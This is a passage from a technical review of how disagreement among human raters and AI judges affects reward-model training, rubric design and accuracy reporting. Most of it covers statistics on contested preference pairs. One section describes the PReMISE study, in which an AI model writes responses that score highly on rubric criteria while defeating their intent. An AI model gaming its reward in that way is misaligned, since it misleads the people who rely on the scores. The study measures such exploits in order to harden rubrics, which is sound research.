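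Random variation between training runs is a likely cause. Gemini and DeepSeek gave whole-number ratings from 1 to 10, so a two-point gap is 2/9 = 0.22 of the maximum gap and a three-point gap is 3/9 = 0.33. By the published formula, thresholds of 0.25 and 0.30 therefore both drop responses with a gap of at least three points, but the two runs scored 0.301 and 0.330. If both runs followed the formula, the same rule can give scores almost 0.03 apart. The reported confidence intervals for HealthBench, about 0.01 either way on the full test, reflect the choice of test questions but not variation between training runs.

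The choice of grader also matters because GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the HealthBench grader. When a different AI model, GLM-5.3-Flash, graded the same responses, the combined method still came first, scoring 0.355 compared with 0.332 for DeepSeek as the only judge. But dropping contested criteria with Gemini and DeepSeek as judges scored 0.322, below DeepSeek alone, so its apparent advantage over the best single judge depended on the grader.

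GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, can be scored without an AI grader. The researchers averaged five training runs for each method and tested on half of the 198 questions. Confidence weighting with DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.372, below the 0.400 for GPT-4o-mini alone. Dropping contested criteria as well raised the score to 0.412, compared with 0.406 for the best single judge. The improvement over single judges was not statistically significant. In another test, with the answer choices in ten different orders, the combined method scored 39.3% and the best single judges 38.4%, again without a significant difference.

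### What the AI judges disagreed about

In four training runs with GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model as judges, the rule dropped about 25% of 25,600 responses. GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating to 99.6% of the dropped responses. Most of this disagreement therefore arose because the DeepSeek model was stricter, unlike a dispute between people who want opposite things from a response.

A rule based on the gap between ratings works poorly when one judge is stricter than the other. Suppose one judge always rates responses 1.5 points higher than the other. Both judges rank the responses identically, and the constant difference would not affect training because GRPO compares each score with the group average. But a threshold of 1.2 points would drop every response. Subtracting each judge's usual rating before measuring the gap would avoid this.

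Some of the dropped responses contained clear errors. One rubric required the response to state that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The model's response argued that overriding the child's refusal could be justified. DeepSeek rated it 1.96 and GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99. By the rubric, DeepSeek was right, and dropping the response discarded a useful correction. Confidence weighting would not have helped either, because GPT-4o-mini's average of 4.99 out of 5 indicates almost complete confidence in the mistaken rating. Liu and colleagues warn that dropping could also remove cases in which only one judge detects a safety problem.

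They also tried to learn from the dropped responses. They stored each one, waited 10, 20 or 50 training steps, and scored it by how much more or less likely the updated model was to write it. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, reuse gave HealthBench scores of 0.279 to 0.286, compared with 0.336 without it. With Gemini and DeepSeek, the scores were 0.248 to 0.284, compared with 0.295. All the completed tests of reuse used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. The 0.336 baseline appears to come from full training, so LoRA may account for part of the gap with DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini.

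This method's failure is only weak evidence against keeping contested responses at a lower weight. Its new scores came from changes in the model being trained, not from the judges' ratings, so the experiment did not test whether those ratings still contained useful information.

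## What accuracy means when the test raters disagree

Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B. A preference model that predicts A matches 60% of them, the most any single answer could match. If the test set records only the majority's choice, the same prediction counts as correct. Accuracy figures are therefore hard to compare unless researchers say what they counted as the right answer. In the CoVal validation study, the rubrics ordered about 75% of pairs the same way as the average ranking but predicted only a little over 60% of individual choices.

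### One vote, the majority or the full share

A test can compare a prediction with one rater's vote, with the majority's choice or with the share of raters who chose each response. Suppose a share m of people prefer the more popular response, and the model picks that response with probability a. Its expected accuracy on single votes is

a × m + (1 - a) × (1 - m) = (1 - m) + a × (2m - 1)

If each pair is scored against a single rater's vote, picking the more popular response instead of the other one raises expected accuracy from 5% to 95% on a pair that splits people 95/5, but only from 40% to 60% on a 60/40 pair. Scoring this way therefore gives contested pairs less weight, while scoring against the majority's choice weights every pair equally.

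This can change which model looks better. Suppose raters split 95/5 on 600 test pairs and 60/40 on another 400. Model X picks the popular response in 90% of the first group and 55% of the second. Model Y picks it in 86% and 70%.

| Test | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Majority's choice, all pairs | 76.0% | 79.6% |
| Single votes, all pairs | 72.0% | 71.0% |
| Majority's choice, 95/5 pairs only | 90.0% | 86.0% |

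Model Y reproduces the group's decisions better, but Model X is slightly better at pleasing a randomly chosen person because it makes fewer of the mistakes that almost everyone would dislike.

With a small panel, the recorded majority depends partly on chance. If three raters decide the label, a model that always predicts the more popular response will appear wrong on about a third of pairs where the wider population of raters splits 60/40.

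Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident a model is. A model that gives A a 60% chance of winning and one that gives it 95% have both picked A, so they get the same accuracy. If 60% of raters prefer A, the squared error against that share is 0 for the first model and 0.35² = 0.12 for the second. If the test records single votes instead, the expected Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.36. The gap between the models is the same, but even a perfect forecast can't average below 0.24 on this pair. A Brier score close to 0.25 therefore doesn't always mean that a model has learned little.

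### Is rater agreement a ceiling?

Researchers often treat the rate at which raters agree as the highest accuracy a model can reach. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 16 experts compared long research reports written by AI systems. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Fleiss' kappa was 0.43 overall, ranging from 0.35 for the arts to 0.50 for law and regulation.

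Lv and colleagues then trained a language model to write a rubric for each research question, and an AI judge used the rubric to score both reports. With the best version, the judge scored the experts' preferred report higher in 65.68% of held-out pairs. The researchers call 71.4% a practical upper bound and conclude that most of the remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs, not from the model's limitations.

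A model's accuracy can exceed the average agreement between raters, as the 60/40 pair shows. Two randomly chosen raters agree on it only 52% of the time, but a model that always predicts A matches 60% of raters. The model does better because it never picks the minority answer, while a randomly chosen rater picks it 40% of the time. If m is the share of raters in the majority, two raters agree at a rate of m² + (1 - m)², which is lower than m unless raters are unanimous or evenly split.

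Lv and colleagues also tested their model against the majority vote of three experts, which is easier to match than a single expert's choice. The experts themselves matched the majority about 86% of the time on average, because all three matched it when they were unanimous and two of the three did when they split. This figure is somewhat inflated because each expert's own vote counted toward the majority.

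The highest accuracy a model can expect depends on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs. If every pair split experts 83/17, two experts would agree 71.4% of the time, and a model that always picked the more popular report would match 83% of single votes and 92% of three-vote majorities. But two experts would also agree 71.4% of the time if all experts agreed on 43% of pairs and split evenly on the other 57%. In that case, no model could expect to match more than 71.4% of either single votes or three-vote majorities.

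These are the two extremes, so the ceiling for this test lies between 71.4% and 92%. Three votes per pair can't narrow the range, because both cases produce the same number of unanimous votes. The model's accuracy of 65.68% is 73% of the way from guessing to the lower ceiling, but only 37% of the way to the higher one. Lv and colleagues asked experts to compare only the two best reports for each question, so many pairs may be close in quality. A better test of their explanation is the model's accuracy on the unanimous pairs, which should be far above 65.68% if ambiguity causes most of the errors.

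The same caution applies to InstructGPT's reward models. They matched the contractors about as often as the contractors matched each other, which makes them look almost perfect, but the best possible accuracy could have been as high as 84%.

### Removing contested pairs from the test

In the example with 1,000 pairs, Model X matches the majority's choice 76% of the time. If the researchers remove the 400 contested pairs from the test set, X's reported accuracy rises to 90%, although the model hasn't changed. Filtering also puts X ahead of Y. To interpret the 90%, readers need to know coverage was 60%.

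This problem arises in *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026), which had five AI judges score news summaries and compared the results with experts' ratings. The measure was Kendall's tau, a correlation based on how often two sets of scores put items in the same order. Tau was 0.501 for the judges' average score, over 1,280 ratings. It was 0.550 for their majority score, but over only 974 ratings, because a majority score exists only where at least three judges gave the same number. Han and Kim warn readers not to compare the two figures. On a set of chatbot replies, the majority score correlated less with human ratings than the average did, so the effect of switching to a majority score is hard to predict.

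A filter based on raters' votes can't be applied to new responses, because nobody has voted on them. The model can instead withhold a prediction when its uncertainty is high. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a model that generates many possible scores for each response, and treated a pair as uncertain when it was unclear which response's scores were higher. On the helpfulness pairs of RMB, a benchmark for reward models, accuracy was 80.8% over all pairs and 88.1% when the most uncertain 30% were excluded. These figures imply an accuracy of about 64% on the excluded pairs.

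The improvement was smaller on tasks with objectively correct answers, averaging 2.8 percentage points at the same coverage. When the model had to choose a response for every prompt, penalising responses with widely spread scores helped by less than 0.4 points. Most of the benefit in these tests therefore came from withholding predictions, which is possible only if a person or another system can handle the withheld cases.

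### Reward models and contested pairs

A model can withhold predictions on contested pairs only if it can recognise them. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether models can do this, using HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. They looked at both contested pairs in general and strongly contested ones, in which each response had at least one rater who found it significantly better. Strongly contested pairs made up 15% of HelpSteer2 and 11% of MultiPref.

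Ideally, a reward model would give two responses similar scores when raters are split. Zhang and colleagues trained one model to predict HelpSteer2's five-point helpfulness scores. The average gap between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 points on pairs where raters agreed and 0.86 on pairs that most raters considered tied. On contested pairs the gap was 1.22, about halfway between the two, and it rose to 1.34 on strongly contested pairs.

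An AI judge had a similar problem, often declaring a winner when raters disagreed or agreed on a tie. In MultiPref, it declared a winner in 73.1% of pairs where raters agreed on a winner, 73.8% of contested pairs and 42.6% of agreed ties. In HelpSteer2, the figures were 64.6%, 57.3% and 51.9%.

Zhang and colleagues then tried reward models that predict a distribution of opinions. One is a Gaussian model like those Fang and colleagues later used for best-of-N selection and PPO training, except that it learns from graded votes. A difference of less than 0.5 between two rewards counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training adjusts the distributions to match the share of raters who gave each answer.

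Graded votes contain information about spread that a plain choice between A and B lacks. Suppose the average difference is 1 in A's favour. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of raters will slightly prefer A, 16% will significantly prefer A and almost nobody will prefer B. With a standard deviation of 2, it predicts that 40% will significantly prefer A and 23% will prefer B.

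The table shows accuracy and detection scores on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. The detection score (AUROC) is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen contested pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed one, so 0.5 is no better than chance:

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
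| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Gaussian, A-or-B votes | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Gaussian, graded votes | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicts the share of each score from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The Bradley–Terry models were slightly worse than chance at finding contested pairs. The Gaussian model with graded votes did better without losing any accuracy. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy against every rater's vote, so contested pairs limit how high it can go. Readers can therefore infer little from a figure of 66% about how well a model does where raters agree.

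Even the best detection score, 0.648, is modest. It means the model scores a randomly chosen agreed pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen contested one about 35% of the time. A builder who used this model to decide which pairs to drop would also drop many pairs on which people agree.

The diffusion model came later and used the same HelpSteer2 ratings. Wang and colleagues checked whether its scores for a response fell into separate clusters, as they should if some people like the response and others don't. The helpfulness scores formed separate clusters for 55.5% of responses whose human ratings were at least two points apart, but also for 37.6% of the other responses. Using separate clusters as a yes-or-no test for disagreement gives a detection score of about 0.59. The task is slightly different because it concerns single responses, but the more flexible model was apparently no better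 at finding disagreement than the best earlier model.

It did predict the distribution of helpfulness ratings better than a baseline that predicts the same distribution for every response. Its average distance from the human ratings was 0.80 points, compared with 1.03 for the baseline. For correctness, it did better than the baseline on this measure but worse on two others.

### Prompts without an agreed best answer

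Zhang and colleagues propose removing divisive prompts from benchmarks that use AI judges, because the judges tend to reward one policy where several are defensible. When raters were split over whether a chatbot should comply or refuse, the AI judge preferred the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. In a separate test on ambiguous prompts, the judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to those that asked the user to clarify.

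They searched for such prompts in WildBench, a benchmark based on real conversations, using the model that predicts the share of each score. They ranked prompts by how divisive the model predicted five leading systems' responses would be, then read the top 50. In 21 of these, some systems complied and others refused, and WildBench's AI judge preferred compliance every time. Another eight prompts were ambiguous. In six of those, one system asked for clarification, and it lost in five.

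Removing these prompts is reasonable if the benchmark is meant to measure general ability, because a system shouldn't lose points for following a defensible policy. But developers also need to know what a system does with contested requests. Reporting results for these prompts separately would serve both purposes.

### Reporting accuracy by level of agreement

Researchers can do the same with any test set that has several votes per item. Five people labeled each turn in *UPHELD*, a dataset of conversations described in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026). All five agreed on about 25% of items. On those, an AI judge matched the human label 93% of the time with a yes-or-no question, but only 63% with a graded scale. The judge did worse on items where people agreed less. A single average over all items would have hidden both effects.

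The votes used to measure agreement on an item should not also serve as its test labels. Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A and 40% prefer response B. When three raters all choose the same response, that response is A 77% of the time, so a model that predicts A will match 77% of the votes on these unanimous pairs but only 60% of new raters' votes. Holding out one rater to supply the test label avoids this problem. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a study of text classification, scored AI models against one human held out from a group of three, then repeated this for the other two. The models agreed with the held-out human much less often on texts that divided people.

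Many test sets have only one vote per pair. Disagreement between AI judges can substitute fairly well for more votes when the question has a right answer. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), people and AI judges graded answers to riddles. People disagreed about correctness in 27% of the cases where two AI judges disagreed, more than eight times the rate where the two judges agreed.

The evidence that an AI judge's uncertainty tracks human disagreement is weaker for preferences. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared an AI judge's uncertainty about its scores with the spread of people's scores. On HelpSteer2, the correlation was weak for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and absent for complexity and verbosity. Researchers who want to report accuracy on contested preferences will probably have to pay for more human votes, at least on a sample of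 the test set.

A useful report would give the following figures for each level of agreement:

- the share of test pairs at that level, including any that the researchers removed or on which the model withheld its prediction
- accuracy on the majority's choice and on single votes
- the model's average predicted probability for the response it picked, next to the share of raters who chose that response

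The last of these is a check of calibration. If a model gives its choice a 90% chance on pairs that split people 60/40, it is overconfident even if it always picks the more popular response.

### Agreement as a reason to keep a criterion

Builders also use agreement to choose criteria, assuming that a criterion is sound if judges apply it consistently. Two studies with AI judges give reasons to doubt this.

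Han and Kim tested whether clearer wording would make AI judges agree more with each other and with people. They divided existing rubrics into 75 narrower criteria and found the ones on which five AI judges disagreed most. A language model then rewrote these, using the judges' explanations but no human ratings. The table shows how agreement changed compared with the original rubrics, with 95% confidence intervals:

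| Dataset | Change in agreement among AI judges (alpha) | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval, news summaries | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | -0.007 (-0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench, medical responses | -0.012 (-0.031 to 0.007) | -0.023 (-0.043 to -0.003) |
| USR, chatbot replies | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (-0.011 to 0.023) |

Only the increase in alpha on SummEval was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The measures of human agreement differ between datasets, so values in the last column can be compared only within a row.

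On SummEval, rewriting the contested criteria made the AI judges noticeably more consistent but no closer to the experts. Rewriting the same number of other criteria, chosen at random, left alpha almost unchanged (0.572, compared with 0.577 originally), so choosing the contested ones mattered for consistency. But agreement with the experts was slightly higher after the random rewrites (0.516) than after the targeted ones (0.494), a difference that could be due to chance.

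Han and Kim's explanation is that a contested criterion has more than one reading, and an editor without human ratings can't tell which one people had in mind. The rewritten wording may lead the judges to agree on a different reading. The results don't rule out a small improvement, and those for HealthBench are not very informative because the rewrites affected only 15% of the test cases. Three of the five judges also came from the same model family as the editor, which may have made the editor's wording especially clear to them.

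*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agreement protects a rubric against exploitation. For example, a rubric that asks for a "helpful, factual" answer might lead an AI judge to reward a fluent reply that invents a shop's returns policy. The researchers had one AI model write responses meant to score highly on a criterion while violating its intent. They counted a response as a successful attack if an AI judge gave it at least 7 out of 10 and another AI model, which didn't see the score, confirmed the violation.

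They compared rubrics from six methods. AgentEval derives criteria from a description of the task, while Inverse CAI, AutoRule, CritiQ, Auto-Rubric and their own method, PReMISE, extract them from preference data. Accuracy here means how often AI judges using the rubric picked the preferred response in held-out pairs:

| Rubric | Agreement among AI judges (alpha) | Successful attacks | Accuracy |
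|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.582 | 33.0% | 68.2% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.558 | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| PReMISE, before repairs | 0.531 | 46.4% | 65.0% |
| AutoRule | 0.513 | 50.2% | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 0.358 | 43.9% | 68.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.319 | 29.7% | 68.7% |

The judges agreed least when using Auto-Rubric, yet it had the fewest successful attacks and the highest accuracy. Inverse CAI had the second-highest agreement and was the easiest to exploit. AgentEval had both high agreement and few successful attacks, so high agreement doesn't make a rubric vulnerable. The rubrics also differ in many other ways, and the attack rates are approximate. When people checked the confirmed violations, a majority of three agreed with 72.7% of them.

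The repairs are more informative because each changes a single rubric. Roy and colleagues first dropped criteria on which the preferred response too rarely scored higher. Length, for instance, may distinguish many pairs, but the longer response may be preferred only half the time. Dropping such criteria raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%, while agreement among the judges fell from 0.531 to 0.499. They separately rewrote criteria to close loopholes, which reduced successful attacks from 46.4% to 36.0% and left agreement and accuracy almost unchanged.

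Some evidence also favours selecting criteria by agreement. *CalibratedRubric* (2026), cited by Han and Kim, drops criteria that AI judges apply inconsistently, and its rubrics then matched human labels more closely on one benchmark. An inconsistent criterion adds noise to the scores, so dropping it can help even if agreement is a poor guide to whether the remaining criteria are good.

When people who resemble the intended users agree that a criterion matters, their agreement is direct evidence of what they want, whereas agreement among AI judges that a response meets the criterion shows only that those judges interpret it the same way. Before keeping a criterion because AI judges agree on it, a builder can check the rubric's accuracy on held-out human choices with and without it. If the rubric will serve as a reward for training, the builder should also test whether responses can score highly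 on the criterion while defeating its purpose. When AI judges disagree on a criterion, Han and Kim suggest collecting a small set of human labels to decide which interpretation is right. This may save a useful criterion that a simple agreement threshold would drop.
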